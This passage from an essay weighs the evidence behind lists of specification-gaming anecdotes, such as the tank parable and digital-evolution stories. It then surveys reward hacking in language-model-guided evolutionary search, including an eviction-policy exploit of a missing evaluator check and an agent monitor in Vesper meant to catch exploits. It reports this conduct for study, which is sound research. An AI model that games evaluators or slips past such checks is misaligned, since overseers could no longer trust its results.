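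The worst case is the video game Elite Dangerous, which probably should not be on the list at all. In 2016, its computer-controlled opponents began to attack players with absurdly powerful weapons. The developer explained that a networking fault had allowed the opponents to merge the properties of different weapons. A reader of Armstrong's post found an explanation by one of the game's programmers and concluded that no learning had been involved. Both copies of the list include the case anyway. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out*, a set of one-line summaries, presents the fault as something the software did, with algorithms that "exploited flaws in the rules" of the game to invent new weapons.

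Hackaday made a similar change to the food and poison experiment. Its article described an AI that was trained to identify mushrooms but turned out to be unreliable in the real world. Ellefsen and colleagues had evolved networks in a simulation and never tested them on real mushrooms.

Short entries also make some exploits look more robust than they were. The summary of Ofria's experiment stops before his final fix, and the entry for Q\*bert gives the highest score but not the many games in which the same network did badly.

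The wording of the retellings adds intention. Armstrong wrote of organisms "playing dumb" and of agents "deliberately" crashing their opponents, although selection alone explains both. In the first comment under Krakovna's blog post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, someone objected that even "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and chooses to violate it. Krakovna's definition requires no such knowledge, but a reader who sees only the one-line version could easily miss that.

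### The tank detector

The tank parable shows how much a story can change in retelling. Branwen collected versions from several decades and found that almost every detail varied. The photographs showed forests in some versions and deserts in others. Depending on the version, the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or differences in how the film was developed. No version named the researchers, and any citations led only to other retellings.

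One of the earliest printed versions that Branwen found was written in 1992 by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a legend. In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus retold it without calling it a legend.

The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had attended a talk on a network trained to detect tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague, whose project planned to remove differences in overall brightness from the images. If so, the network probably could not have made that mistake. The Army then classified the final reports, so the researchers could not publish an answer, and over the years people came to retell Fredkin's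 suggestion as a finding.

Retellings can get a story wrong even when it has a good source. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. Branwen found a 2017 article that presented the flaw as an accident.

The stories from digital evolution are much better sourced than the tank parable, because nearly all of them come from a named researcher who ran the experiment, or worked closely with those who did, and can answer questions. The nearest real equivalent to the tank story also has a named source, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. He described a project to recognise 54 classes of insects, in which student workers photographed the specimens one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol around the specimens and differed from day to day, and the classifier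 learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles. Dietterich concluded that the order should be randomised, which is also how Ellefsen and colleagues fixed their experiment.

Branwen argues that people should stop telling the tank story even as an illustration, because a myth cannot show how common or how serious the problem is. Alex Irpan, a Google researcher whose list Krakovna also used, was more relaxed about weak sources in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He passed on three stories from other researchers, noting that they were secondhand but that none sounded implausible to him. He was right to label them as secondhand, but plausibility is a poor test of whether a story is true, since the tank story sounds plausible too.

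### What a collection of exploits can show

Even a perfectly accurate list would say little about how often exploits happen. The number of entries depends on how many experiments people run, N, the share that produce an exploit, p, and the share of those exploits that someone reports, r:

expected entries = N × p × r

A list of reported exploits doesn't show how common exploits are. Suppose a list has 60 entries and one exploit in a hundred gets reported, so about 6,000 occurred. If researchers ran 20,000 experiments, 30 percent of them produced an exploit, but if they ran two million, only 0.3 percent did. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers also tell amusing failures and forget dull successes, which makes exploits seem more common than they are, while exploits that nobody notices are never listed, which makes them seem rarer.

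In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued more broadly against relying on anecdotes in AI safety. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers noted down the most impressive signs their animals made and rarely checked how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommended control conditions, clearer theories and less language that attributes thoughts to machines.

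They did not direct this criticism at specification gaming, which they cited as well documented and as one reason to think that scheming is possible in principle. The distinction is fair. Anyone with the test and the program can check that GenProg could pass a sorting test with an empty list, but a claim about what a system intends needs much more evidence. Their advice still applies to anyone who uses the evolutionary stories as evidence of how often such behavior occurs, or who takes "playing dead" as an early sign of deception.

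Defenders of the lists can reply that a single example is often enough. Ofria's organisms, for instance, are a counterexample to the belief that only an intelligent system could cheat on a test. A long list is also evidence against the suggestion that each designer was simply careless. Krakovna and colleagues used their roughly 60 examples in this way, to show how many different ways a system can meet an objective without doing what its designer intended.

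The stories are strong evidence that loopholes are hard to foresee, since competent people repeatedly missed them, but weaker evidence that loopholes are hard to close, because in most of the 2018 stories the researchers fixed the fault once they had seen it. The hard part was noticing the fault. Krcah, for example, found his somersaulting poles only because he watched them.

The study of GenProg's published patches found that most of them simply deleted functionality. It is more useful than any list of examples for judging how often such exploits occur, because it examined the system's ordinary output as well as the funny cases. Researchers now do something similar for language models, using sets of tasks to count how often a model exploits its specification.

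### Evolutionary search with language models

Evolutionary computation has changed since 2018. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model writes the variations that random mutation used to supply. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues, describes the cycle. The system gives the model some of the better-scoring programs, the model writes new ones, and an evaluator, usually provided by the user, runs and scores each one. The evaluator, which the paper calls the fitness function, can be exploited as earlier fitness functions were. Because a language model can make large, sensible edits in one step, an exploit that once needed a lucky series of mutations may now take a single rewrite.

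*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 academic mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months, in a project that supported more than 2,300 experiments. It describes reward hacking, a closely related name for specification gaming, as a constant problem and compares the users to laboratory scientists, who must rule out errors in their instruments while they study nature. The team added an automatic check for flaws in experimental design. Users found it helpful, though there is limited evidence that it improved results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports unintentional reward hacking, in a search for better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity.

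One exploit can spoil a whole evolutionary search. Suppose 1 percent of programs in a population use an exploit that gives them twice as many offspring as the rest. The ratio of exploiting programs to others doubles every generation, from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven, when they make up 56 percent of the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this danger and a defence against it. In the paper's system, called Vesper, a second AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluation, and the system bars those suspected of using exploits from becoming parents. This check should be harder to evade than the fixed set of numbers in Ofria's first test, but any exploit the agent misses will still spread.

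*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case. As a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each word or word fragment. When memory is short, an eviction policy decides which results to keep. The researchers searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program that uses a language model to edit code. Their evaluator accepted each candidate's list of items to keep without checking that its length matched the memory limit. A policy that exceeds the limit can keep items that other policies must discard, and evolution produced a "no-op" program that exploited the missing check. OpenEvolve also did not enforce the markers around the part of the program that the model was allowed to edit, and its standard instructions to the model did not mention them.

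The researchers printed the code of the exploit, explained its cause, added the missing check and retested the corrected programs. When a second exploit turned up at iteration 1,264 of another search, they rejected that program and reported one from iteration 1,073 that the search had discarded. In the 2018 collection, only the Q\*bert exploits, which had their own paper, came with such an exact record from the time of the experiment. The other 2026 accounts give less detail. The study of mathematicians gives the number of experiments but not how many involved reward hacking. Even the eviction researchers ran their longer search only once, and they wrote that they could not tell whether its honest result was robust or lucky.
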